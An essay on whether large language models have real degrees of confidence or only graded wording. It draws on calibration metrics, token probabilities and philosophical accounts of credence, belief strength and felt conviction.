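# Do AI systems have degrees of confidence, or only graded ways of speaking?

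## What the question is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often include expressions of confidence in what they write. Suppose a user asks one for Barack Obama's year of birth and it answers "almost certainly 1961". The user then asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* made its debut, and it answers "possibly a station in Seattle". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this second question as an example of a fact about something very rare. If a person gave these two answers, a listener would infer that the person was surer about Obama than about the station. It is not obvious that the adverbs reflect any such difference in a language model. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people write "almost certainly" about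 famous dates and "possibly" about obscure broadcasts, so it may have picked up the adverbs in the same way as it picked up spelling.

At least three different things could be going on inside the model here, and it helps to give them names.

On the *wording-only* hypothesis, the model has graded wording, meaning that its output expresses stronger and weaker confidence, but no internal scale behind it. An internal scale is a quantity inside a system that varies by degrees with how likely the system takes something to be, and that the system uses as a measure of that likelihood. Without one, something else has to determine which adverb the model uses, and a surface feature of the question would be enough. Yona and colleagues describe one such shortcut, which is to hedge whenever the prompt contains a rare name. A model that followed this rule would produce the two answers above. It would also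 write "possibly" about a rare name even when it gets the fact right every time.

On the *unread-scale* hypothesis, the model has an internal scale of confidence, but its wording does not come from that scale. For example, the scale might affect whether the model declines to answer, while its adverbs follow habits of style from training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a term for this condition, "readout failure", which means that the signal exists but does not reach the words.

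On the *read-out* hypothesis, the model has the scale and bases its wording on it. If the value for the television station had been higher, the wording would have been stronger, even with the same question. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the scale measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a readout of how probable the words of the answer were from a richer evaluation of how good the answer is. Different hypotheses could also hold for different subjects, so that a model reads a scale when it does arithmetic and falls back on habit when it does history.

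If the wording-only hypothesis is true, "almost certainly" is at best a guide to how people write about a topic, and it will mislead users wherever the model's abilities differ from those of the people who wrote its training text. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes such differences in GPT-3, a model from 2020, which beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people at simple multiplication. The answer also bears on whether AI systems have attitudes that vary in strength, as human beliefs seem to. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) expects attitudes such as belief, desire and subjective probability to be central to how people understand AI systems, as they are to how people understand each other.

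### From text to token probabilities to words

A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers sum to 1. Each of them is a *token probability*, the probability that the model assigns to that token as the next piece of text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, go through the steps. The model converts every token of the input into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of processing blocks, each of which revises them in the light of how the tokens relate to one another. From the output of the last block it computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

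$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here *x* with subscript *k* is the logit of token *k*, *N* is the size of the vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user can change. If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to about 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.51 at a temperature of 2. The logits and the order of the tokens stay the same at all three temperatures.

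The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Given the question "Who directed Fight Club?", it might pick "David". The program appends "David" to the input and runs the model again, and this time it may pick "Fincher". It generates "almost certainly" and "possibly" in the same way. In the main phase of training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of whichever token came next in the training text, whether that token is part of a name or an expression of confidence.

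Every language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens at every step, but this does not settle whether it has degrees of confidence in claims. If a model gives the token "1961" a probability of 0.9 when stating Obama's birth year, it does not follow that the model is 90 per cent confident that he was born in 1961, or that an adverb such as "probably" in its answer expresses that confidence.

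### Why a token probability is not yet a credence

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. In Chalmers's example, someone whose subjective probability of rain today is one in four has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain. A credence applies to the claim however it is worded, unlike token probabilities, which apply to the words themselves.

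Suppose we ask the model which country in North America has the most people, and it gives a probability of 0.30 to "United States", 0.30 to "USA", 0.35 to "Canada" and a total of 0.05 to other strings. "Canada" is the most probable single answer, but if we asked repeatedly, the model would name the United States six times out of ten. The higher probability of "Canada" doesn't show that the model is more confident in Canada, because the probability of the right answer is split between two common names. These numbers are invented, but the example is adapted from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which named the effect.

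A model that wavers between "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" (a pair from *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, 2025) is not uncertain about any fact. An obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all the phrasings that mean the same thing, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar take a similar approach to measuring uncertainty over meanings in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). This works fairly well for short answers, but Lin and colleagues point out that a complex claim has too many paraphrases, and that they are too hard to demarcate.

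Keeling and Street raise a more basic difficulty. Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.15 to "yes", "sure" and other affirmatives, 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "probably", and 0.05 to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Its credence could be 0.50, the probability of "Yes"; 0.65, the sum over all the affirmatives; or about 0.81, the affirmative share of the yeses and noes alone. The third calculation leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim if any token does, though it looks the most principled of the three. There is no evident way to include "probably", because the word itself expresses a degree of confidence, separate from the 0.15 probability the model gives it. Rewording the prompt as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may also change the numbers, although the claim is the same.

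Even after accounting perfectly for different phrasings, there would still be a gap between what people write and what happens. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but people who write about coins mention heads 80 per cent of the time. A model that continues text as people would should give "heads" a probability of 0.8. A model that has to guess the outcome should give it a probability of 1, since always guessing heads is right most often. Only 0.6 is the probability of the event. Each number is correct for some task, and chatbots are typically trained first to imitate text and later to produce the responses that score best, so it is unclear which of these quantities a given token probability approximates.

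Temperature is also a problem, because lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changes the token probabilities but surely not how likely the model takes anything to be. Keeling and Street think this problem can be solved, because there is a good case for using the temperature from training (typically 1). That would not solve the problems with phrasing.

Token probabilities can still be evidence of confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, class them as an implicit indicator of confidence and compare them with the behaviour of rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision. The comparison seems fair, but a rat's waiting time is not the same thing as its confidence, and inferring one from the other requires an argument.

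### Stated confidence

*Stated confidence* is the confidence that a model expresses in its output, as a word, a class or a number. Many papers call it "verbal confidence". Researchers can simply ask for it. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a model a question and its own earlier answer, with instructions to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

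Wagner and Abend prefer stated probabilities to token probabilities as a source of estimates about the world, because a stated probability is about the claim rather than a string of words. But a stated probability may still be mimicry. Keeling and Street argue that language models learn to reproduce human language by mechanisms unlike those through which people acquire it, so a report that would be good evidence of a credence in a person need not be good evidence of one in a model. They add that the number is sampled, like the rest of the model's output, so a model that states 75 per cent might have stated 85 on another draw.

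One way to check the wording is to compare it with how consistently the model gives the same answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, rate the decisiveness of an assertion from 0 to 1, then ask the model the question several more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If 8 out of 20 do, the model's confidence on this measure is 0.6. A flat assertion has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.4 too high, while a suitably hedged one would match. A close match is desirable in a chatbot, but it does not show that the wording comes from an inner scale. The rule about rare names would produce some of the same match, because a model's answers also tend to vary when the names are rare.

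### Calibration and discrimination

Most research on stated confidence compares it with the facts, and there are two quite different things to compare. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level. If a model states 75 per cent for each of a hundred answers and 75 of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated at that level; if 50 are, it is overconfident. In symbols, with *p* for the stated probability, perfect calibration requires

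$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

for every *p*. To get a single figure, researchers often sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error. A model that states 0.9 a hundred times and is right 70 times, and states 0.6 a hundred times and is right 60 times, has gaps of 0.2 and 0 and so an error of 0.1.

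*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the model uses. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Someone draws one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets they would win. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the bettor loses only one of the four possible pairings, 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

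A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Yona, Geva and Matias imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not discriminate at all between right and wrong answers. An appendix to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows that two answers are enough to produce the reverse. If a model gives the correct answer 0.99 and the wrong one 0.95, for instance, it ranks them perfectly, but the scores are far too high. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads users to misread the score, while a score with no discrimination is uninformative.

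Neither measure can show which of the three hypotheses is true. Lin and colleagues observe that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Or suppose a model follows the rule about rare names. It states 0.9 for a hundred questions about famous names and gets 90 right, and states 0.4 for a hundred questions about rare names and gets 40 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.77 if ties count as half a win, yet it has no internal scale, only a rule that sorts questions into two groups. Bad scores are also inconclusive. A model with an excellent internal scale that writes "almost certainly" after every answer will have no discrimination and, unless it is nearly always right, poor calibration.

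### Order and distance

The two measures also require different kinds of scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, while on an *interval* scale the distances between values are also meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who was faster but not by how much. Finishing times also show the gaps between runners.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Squaring the four confidences in the betting example gives 0.81, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.04, and the bettor still wins three times out of four. But squaring ruins calibration, because answers that had a confidence of 0.6 and were right 60 per cent of the time now have a confidence of 0.36. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidences that models state are often on the wrong scale, even when their order is informative.

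Differences between credences have definite sizes. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 is as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9, and on a bet that pays 100 dollars, either step adds ten dollars to the expected winnings. The ends of the scale also have fixed meanings. Chalmers contrasts credence with desire, which has no obvious absolute scale. So if a model's confidence ranks its answers well, that may be evidence of an inner quantity that can be greater or smaller, but it is not yet evidence of credences. The model might rank Obama's birth year above the television station without there being any fact about how far above. Whether such a ranking would be enough for some beliefs to be stronger than others depends on what the strength of a belief is. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a separate intensity or a matter of what the belief does.

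## Strength in the attitude, in the content, or in the feeling

"More confident" can mean at least four things. Suppose Ann is more confident that it will rain tomorrow than that it will snow. Philosophers divide a state such as a belief into its *content*, which is what the person believes (here, that it will rain), and the *attitude* the person takes to that content, such as believing, wanting or supposing it. Ann may take the same attitude to rain and to snow, but more strongly to rain. She may have an ordinary belief, with no strength of its own, whose content is that rain is more probable than snow. She may feel more conviction when she thinks about rain. Or her belief about rain may be harder to change.

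These usually go together, which is presumably why one phrase covers them all, but they can differ. Suppose you have two coins. You know that one is fair and that the other is biased, but not which way or how strongly. You would treat them alike if offered a bet on heads, and your credence in heads is 0.5 for both. Yet you believe that the fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and that the biased coin has some other chance. So the strength of the attitude is the same, but the belief about the chance is different. Equal credences can also differ in how easily evidence shifts them. If each coin lands heads ten times in a row, your credence that the fair coin will land heads next should stay at 0.5. If you started out treating every possible bias of the other coin as equally likely, your credence for that coin should rise to 11/12, or about 0.92.

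Beliefs about chances can differ in the same way. Two people may both believe that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads, one because she has tossed it ten thousand times and the other because a stranger told him so, and he will drop the belief long before she does.

The feeling of confidence can vary independently of all of these. Most people are as certain that 2 + 3 = 5 as they are of anything, yet they feel nothing in particular when they think about it. A gambler at a roulette table may feel sure that red is coming up while sincerely believing that the chance of red is 18 in 37. That feeling disappears when the ball lands on black, but nobody is going to talk him out of believing that 2 + 3 = 5.

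Resistance to change is probably the easiest of the four accounts of confidence to rule out. The philosopher Gilbert Harman guessed that believing one thing more strongly than another might just mean finding it harder to give up. Richard Holton answers with an example. You believe that Brutus is honourable, but rumours to the contrary mount up. You keep the belief but confide in him less freely. You would do so even if you knew that no more evidence would arrive and that you would never change your mind, so the prospect of changing it can't be what makes you careful. Some philosophers have tried to base a theory of strength on felt conviction, but the earlier example of the sum suggests why that is difficult. The remaining two, attitude and content, are much harder to separate.

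### A credence of 0.5 and a belief in a 50 per cent chance

Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, list Holton among the philosophers who accept that there are beliefs but deny that there are credences. Holton starts from a question that the philosopher David Lewis thought too easy to need an argument. Suppose you are sure that a coin is fair, and someone will toss it at noon. To what degree do you believe that it will land heads? Lewis answered 50 per cent, of course. Holton doubts that this is obvious, because the answer assumes both a full belief that heads has a 50 per cent chance and a separate, half-strength belief that the coin will land heads. Everyone agrees that people can have the full belief about the chance. It is less clear what the half-strength belief would add, since the full belief could lead someone to bet at even odds just as well.

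Holton gives two arguments, which he admits are weak, for placing the number in the content of a belief rather than in the attitude. The first is that people say "I believe there's a 60 per cent chance of rain" and never "I believe to the 60 per cent level that it will rain". The second is that nobody seems to have had numerical thoughts about probability, or known how to calculate with them, until the seventeenth century. It is easier to believe that people then acquired beliefs about a new subject than a new kind of attitude.

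His main argument comes from problems like this one. One woman in a hundred has a certain cancer. A test is positive for 90 per cent of the women who have it and for 9 per cent of those who don't. How probable is it that a woman with a positive result has the cancer? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.09} \approx 0.09$$

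In a survey of experienced physicians that Holton describes, fewer than one in ten solved a problem of this kind when it was stated in percentages. About half of physicians got it right when the facts came as counts: of 1,000 women, 10 have the cancer and 9 of these test positive, while 89 of the other 990 also test positive. The answer is then 9 divided by 98. Holton argues that if probabilities were strengths of belief, the version with percentages should be easier, because it gives people the credences that Bayes' rule needs, whereas with counts they would have to work these out first. The opposite result makes sense if people treat probabilities as another subject for calculation.

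This seems right about word problems. It is weaker evidence about other cases, because a credence might guide a person's bets and hedges even if the person can't do arithmetic with it on demand. Holton limits his claim to beliefs that people can put into words, and he allows that unconscious systems may well use probabilistic information. He also allows for a coarse kind of partial belief. On his account, you believe something outright if you treat it as a live possibility and don't treat its denial as one, and you partially believe it if you treat both as live. Someone who makes one plan in case a friend turns up and another in case she doesn't partially believe that she will, and need not have any view about which is more likely. A possibility can also have some probability without being live. Most people would grant that there is a tiny probability of a meteor destroying their city tomorrow,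 but they leave it out of their plans. Holton thinks these partial beliefs shouldn't be called credences.

### Likelihood as an inner magnitude

Carruthers (2025), in *Do Attitudes Come in Degrees?*, agrees with Holton that beliefs don't come in degrees, but he puts graded quantities at the very centre of decision-making. They are what psychologists call *analog-magnitude representations*, inner quantities that vary continuously with what they stand for, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. An analog magnitude for likelihood would go up as an outcome came to seem more likely, and an animal could have one without any words or numbers. One can reconstruct Carruthers's argument in four premises:

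1. Almost every animal that anyone has studied has analog-magnitude representations of how likely things are.
2. Animals, including people, also have analog-magnitude representations of how good an outcome would be.
3. These likelihoods and values combine into an expected value for each option, and expected values determine choice.
4. Once likelihood is part of what an animal believes, there is nothing left for a separate strength of belief to explain.

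Beliefs therefore have no strength of their own, and only the likelihood in their content varies. So Carruthers (2025), in *Summary and Conclusions*, lists the claim that credences are real among philosophers' mistakes.

In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers supports the claim about animals by citing a book on foraging by Stephens and Krebs (1986), an article on risk assessment in humans and mice by Balci, Freestone and Gallistel (2009), and one on the perception of probability by Gallistel and colleagues (2014). He complains that philosophers seem unaware of this research. Suppose a bird can visit a bush that has 5 berries on 80 per cent of days or one that has 10 berries on 30 per cent of days. The expected values are 4 and 3, so the bird should visit the first bush. If the second bush starts to have berries on half of the days, its expected value rises to 5, and the bird should switch.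 A bird that reliably switches in cases like this very probably has something inside it that tracks how often each bush has berries.

Evidence of this sort supports the first three premises but gives much less support to the fourth. Suppose the bird simply believes with strength 0.8 that there are berries in the first bush, and with strength 0.3 that there are berries in the second. Multiplying strength by value gives 4 and 3 again, and the bird makes the same choice. An appeal to economy doesn't settle the matter either, because a defender of credences could say that once beliefs have strengths, represented likelihoods explain nothing more.

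A better reason to prefer the content view is that representations can be wrong. If the second bush bears fruit on half of the days and the bird's inner magnitude for it is 0.3, it is natural to say that the bird is mistaken about the bush. A bare strength could be unwise, but it doesn't seem like something that could be mistaken. The defender of credences will answer that a credence of 0.3 also fits the bush badly, and it is then hard to see what the two sides still disagree about. Schwarz (2016), in *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, opposes Carruthers and argues that we should be suspicious of the very idea of ungraded belief. He points out that earthquakes really do vary in strength, even though the numbers we give them are partly a matter of convention, since we could have used a different scale or counted an earthquake's duration as part of its strength. If belief is like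 that, the inner quantity Carruthers describes might just be the strength of the belief under another name.

Whichever description is better, Carruthers's magnitudes meet the definition of an internal scale. So one can deny that beliefs come in degrees and still think there is an internal scale of confidence. This matters when people raise philosophers' doubts about credences in discussions of AI.

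### The boy on the glass bridge

Rowbottom's *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* argues against putting all the probability in the content. A young boy will happily run across a wooden bridge but will only walk across one with a glass bottom. He acts more confidently on some of his beliefs than on others. Yet he has no firm grasp of probability, and it may never have occurred to him that possibility comes in degrees. If he has no representation of probability, his caution can't come from a belief that the glass bridge is less likely to be safe. Rowbottom concludes that the boy must have degrees of belief, and builds a theory of them.

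Moon and Jackson would probably object that the boy is more sophisticated than that. They think a relatively young child can believe that Sally is probably at the mall, that she might be at home, and that she could not be at the North Pole. This sounds right for a child who has started to use words like "probably" and "might", but it is harder to believe of a toddler or one of the mice.

Analog magnitudes give a more general answer. On Carruthers's view, the boy needs no concept of probability, only an inner quantity that is lower for "the glass will hold me" than for "the wood will hold me". Rowbottom infers from the boy's lack of a concept that he has no representation of probability at all, and Carruthers would reject that inference. So the argument seems to work against someone who thinks that being more confident requires the kind of thoughts about probability that adults express in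 sentences, but not against Carruthers.

The bridges are also an imperfect test. The boy may be as sure of the glass as of the wood but dislike seeing the drop beneath his feet. The difference would then be in how bad the crossing seems to him, not in how likely he thinks a fall is. Since choices depend on both, we can't tell from one choice which has changed. It would be more informative to offer him a sweet for correctly guessing which bridge would break first.

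Another of Rowbottom's examples raises doubt about how far the animal evidence extends. In an experiment by Smith and Schull, rats learned to earn a reward by telling a tone that repeated at one pitch from a tone that alternated between two. They also learned that they could skip to a new tone. When the experimenters made the tones harder to classify by bringing the two pitches closer together, the rats did not skip more often. Monkeys and dolphins do use the option to skip in similar experiments. In 2008 Carruthers still explained their behaviour with degrees of belief, together with a mechanism that makes an animal hold off when two plans are almost equally strong, and he thought that rats lacked only the mechanism. Rowbottom suggests a simpler explanation, though he does not claim it is true. The rats may fully believe one thing or the other every time, and just be wrong more often as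 the pitches converge.

If that is right, an animal could accurately track how often a bush bears fruit without tracking how likely it is to have heard a tone correctly. How often the bush bears fruit is a fact about the bush, whereas confidence in an answer concerns the animal's own chance of error in a particular case. Evidence that an animal represents one is not by itself evidence that it represents the other.

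### Amy's package

Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that every credence is a thought about *evidential probability*, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Lennertz arrives at evidential probability by eliminating the alternatives, using the example of Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived. She is not thinking about an objective chance, because the package is either there or not, and she knows that its chance of being there is now 0 or 1. She doesn't seem to be thinking about how often packages arrive across some range of cases. If she were thinking about her own credence, the account would be circular.

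The content view offers a simple explanation of why it seems irrational to be 75 per cent confident of something and also 75 per cent confident of its opposite. The two beliefs contradict each other, provided that the everyday notion of probability obeys the mathematical rules, which Lennertz admits is controversial. The view can also account for complicated thoughts. Amy might think it 50 per cent likely that her package has arrived if it is at least twice as likely that her mailman is back from vacation as that the post office has lost the package. That can be the content of a thought, though a single strength of belief could hardly capture it. It is not obvious that Carruthers's magnitudes could capture it either, so the feature that lets them fit the case of the boy on the bridge may make them too simple for Amy's thought.

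The best-known objection to this view is the *inscrutable evidence argument*. In Lennertz's version, which builds on one by Konek, Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of a certain enormous prime number is 1 or 3. The prime is

$$2^{82{,}589{,}933} - 1$$

A prime of that size has to end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Amy hasn't worked out which, and since two of the four digits would mean that the package is there, her credence is 0.5. But she does not believe that the evidential probability is 50 per cent. The digit follows by arithmetic from things she already knows, so she believes that her evidence either completely supports the package's arrival or doesn't support it at all, and she can't tell which. (Her evidence supports it completely. The last digits of the powers of two repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and the exponent here leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by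 4, so the power ends in 2 and the prime ends in 1.) Amy therefore has a credence of 0.5 without the matching belief, so the credence can't be that belief.

Lennertz replies that people can accept claims about probability as well as believe them. He takes this idea of *acceptance* from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to reason and act on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. You might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even though you think Einstein's theory is the true one. In another example, Zelda uses an elaborate theory of tipping to work out the tip for her table of five, and each time she gets either 45 or 55 dollars. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is 50 dollars and tells everyone to pay 10, though she is sure 50 is wrong. Amy can likewise accept that the probability is 50 per cent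 while knowing that it isn't, which would explain why she takes bets at even odds and asks a neighbour to look for the package.

Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is a credence. If it is, credences are thoughts about probability, and some of them are acceptances. If only beliefs about probability count as credences, Amy has no credence of 0.5, and we think she has one because she acts exactly as if she did.

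Either version would block the objection, but we still need to explain why Amy accepts 50 per cent and not 20. Lennertz would answer that 50 per cent serves her inquiry better. Presumably it does because she is no more inclined to expect a 1 or a 3 than a 7 or a 9. But being evenly divided looks very much like the credence that the account was supposed to explain. Lennertz could say that Amy only counts the digits and finds that two of the four qualify. That works for digits, but people are also undecided about questions that have no list of options to count.

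Moon and Jackson's notion of probability suggests another solution. They imagine someone who considers whether 567 × 123 = 69,741. He says that this is very unlikely before he does the multiplication, and very likely afterwards. Both remarks seem true in an ordinary sense of "likely", although the equation holds necessarily and an ideal reasoner would never have doubted it. Amy could believe, in that sense, that it is 50 per cent likely that her package has arrived. But "likely" then depends on how far a person has got with her reasoning as well as on her evidence. It becomes harder to say what Amy's belief is about, unless it is about how confident it would be reasonable for her to be, and in that case its content again involves the notion of confidence.

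### Desire

Desires seem to vary in strength at least as clearly as beliefs do, but their strength is harder to measure. Chalmers finds no obvious absolute scale for desire. He adds that its numerical version, which philosophers and economists call *utility*, may be a relative scale, and that it may consist only of preferences, such as wanting coffee more than tea.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers places the strength of a desire, like that of a belief, in what it represents. When you imagine eating a peach, brain systems that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how you represent the peach. The pleasure is an analog magnitude that stands for value, meaning what is good for an organism, so it can be wrong, as a belief can. He makes an exception for the urge to act that often comes with a desire, which he thinks does push towards action. He also finds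 some truth in the idea that intentions vary in strength, but mostly in the sense that some people are more resolute than others.

The comparison with belief is imperfect because value, unlike belief, has no natural end points. An inner magnitude for value could therefore rank options well without ever showing how much better one is than another.

### What each reading would have one look for in a language model

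If confidence is a strong attitude, one should look for a quantity that goes with a claim and affects how far the model relies on it. This quantity need not be about probability. Chalmers expects attitudes that are active at a given moment to be in a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer and text position while processing an input. He expects standing attitudes to be in the *weights*, the parameters set by training. So while the model answers the question about Obama, its activations should contain some quantity that is higher for "he was born in 1961" than for "the series made its debut on a station in Seattle".

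On the content view, one should look for a representation of likelihood, but a likelihood found in a model may not be the model's confidence. Text is full of other people's probabilities. A model that reads "the forecaster put the chance of rain at 70 per cent" has to keep track of the 70 per cent in some form to continue the story sensibly, and it may do this without being at all confident that it will rain. Chalmers makes the general point that finding a content inside a system is not enough, because the system could believe it, want it or only suppose it. A likelihood that the model merely attributes to a character is therefore not its confidence. Nor is a likelihood that concerns only how often something happens, for the reason the rats illustrate. A model might represent the frequency of rain in Seattle very accurately and have no measure of how likely its own answers are to be right.

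A model is often in Amy's position, since what it has learned may imply an answer it hasn't worked out. One could give it a problem like hers, with a calculation too long for it to finish, and ask for its own probability that the package has arrived and the probability that a perfect reasoner with the same information would give. Suppose it answers "50 per cent" to the first question and "either 0 or 100, but I can't tell which" to the second, and then bets at even odds. Its bets could hardly come from a belief about evidential probability in the strict sense. They could still come from an acceptance, from a strength of belief, or from patterns it learned from philosophical texts in its training data.

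On Holton's view, we would look for a much cruder division between claims the model takes for granted and claims it leaves open, along with whatever it can work out in words about chances. Such a model would have no internal scale of confidence, even if its wording were graded.

Resistance is easy to test by objecting to the model's answer and seeing whether the answer changes. But developers can train a model to defer to users or to keep its answers without changing how likely it takes those answers to be true. The two coins make a better test. If a model gives heads a 50 per cent chance for both coins, then after each lands heads ten times, it should still give 50 per cent for the fair coin but a much higher figure for the other.

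What to look for in a model is least clear if confidence is a feeling. The words "I feel sure" could be mimicry, like any other report. And if people can be certain that 2 + 3 = 5 without feeling anything, then a model with no feelings might still be more confident of some things than others.

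## Accounts that need a separate intensity property

Some philosophers think a belief's strength comes from an *intensity property*, a feature of a mental state that makes it stronger or weaker and is distinct from its content and effects. On this view, if Ann is more confident of rain than of snow, her belief about rain has more of this property, and that is why she packs an umbrella and leaves her boots at home. The property is like the heat of a pan, which explains why the pan burns your hand, though the pan would have been just as hot if nobody had touched it.

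Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's distinction between deep and superficial accounts of belief. A deep account identifies having a belief with some feature that causes a person's behaviour and reactions, while a superficial account identifies it with the pattern of behaviour and reactions itself. An intensity property would give us a deep account of a belief's strength, which is appealing because strength could then explain behaviour. If being sure were just a willingness to take certain bets, "She took the bet because she was sure" would explain very little. Defenders of a deep account still have to say what the property is. Philosophers have proposed a feeling, a strength that goes with an inner representation, and something like an emotion.

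### Lively ideas and felt conviction

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as sensations and emotions, and ideas, the fainter copies of them that we use in remembering, imagining and reasoning. Impressions strike the mind with more force and liveliness. Hume used the same property to explain belief. If one person reads a book as a novel and another reads it as history, he thought, both have the same ideas in the same order, but the second conceives the events in a livelier way. Morales (2023), in *Mental strength*, notes that for Hume this liveliness is a way in which an idea occurs, rather than a further piece of content. Hume also calls it a feeling.

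Liveliness doesn't always match belief. A good novel is often livelier than a dull history, even for a reader who believes every word of the history. Hume also called the property firmness and steadiness, among other names, and these fit belief better, since a reader may well have a firm conception of a dull treaty. But "firm" in this sense is hard to tell apart from "confident", so calling a conception firm doesn't explain what confidence is.

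In *Belief State Intensity*, Jacquette (2013) describes the strength of a belief as something people experience when they accept one claim with a greater sense of importance, urgency or priority than another. People do have these experiences, but they are a poor guide to confidence. On the way to the airport, your belief that your passport is in your bag feels much more urgent than your belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but you may well be less sure about the passport.

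The felt account closest to confidence is in Richard Brown's blog post *The Qualitative Character of Conscious Thoughts*. Brown suggests that to believe something is to feel convinced of it to some degree, and he calls this feeling the "quality of conviction". He compares belief to red and desire to green. Shades of red are more like one another than like any green, and in the same way a weak conviction feels more like a firm one than like any desire. As evidence, he points out that people say things like "I feel very strongly that evolution is true". He also borrows Alvin Goldman's thought experiment about someone who has a desire for the first time. That person would seem to learn what having a desire is like, and if desiring has a feel of its own, perhaps believing does too.

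Many people who look for such a feeling fail to find it. They think that 2 + 2 = 4, then that 2 + 3 = 5, and notice no difference. Brown answers that there should be no difference, because the feeling belongs to the attitude and they are equally convinced of both sums. They may also overlook the feeling because they have believed these things since childhood and now believe them "coolly".

A reader of the post offered a rival explanation: the feeling of conviction might be a separate state that confidence causes, just as finally remembering a name that was on the tip of your tongue causes a small burst of pleasure. Brown replied that he had placed the feeling in the attitude and not in the content of the thought. This clarifies his view but doesn't rule out the rival explanation. If confidence causes the feeling, people will still feel more convinced when they are more confident.

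### One intensity for every experience

Morales has a much more developed theory of felt intensity. He argues that all conscious experiences share a single magnitude, *mental strength*, so that a headache, a loud noise and a daydream can be more or less intense in the same sense. The mental strength of an experience is roughly how much of your stream of consciousness it takes up. When you stub your toe, the pain has high mental strength for the few seconds when you can think of nothing else, and less as it fades and you go back to worrying about work.

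Morales's main evidence is that experiences of very different kinds interfere with each other. A bad pain can keep you from noticing what is in front of you, and so can a vivid daydream. Colour and pitch don't interfere this way, since seeing red rather than blue doesn't make it harder to hear a high note. Morales argues that if pains and sights had unrelated intensities, it would be hard to explain why strengthening one weakens the other.

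Morales argues that attention doesn't explain how strong a pain is. You attend to your toe because it hurts, and a mild pain does not usually become excruciating when you give it your full attention. He also denies that a stronger pain is just one that represents more damage to the body. Distraction reliably weakens pain. If it did so by making the representation less accurate, he says, it should sometimes strengthen pain instead, because damage of 5 units could be represented as 7 as easily as 3. This argument seems too quick, since some inaccuracies run in only one direction. A thermometer that you pull out of a roast too early always reads low. Even if Morales is right about pain, that doesn't show that beliefs have mental strength too.

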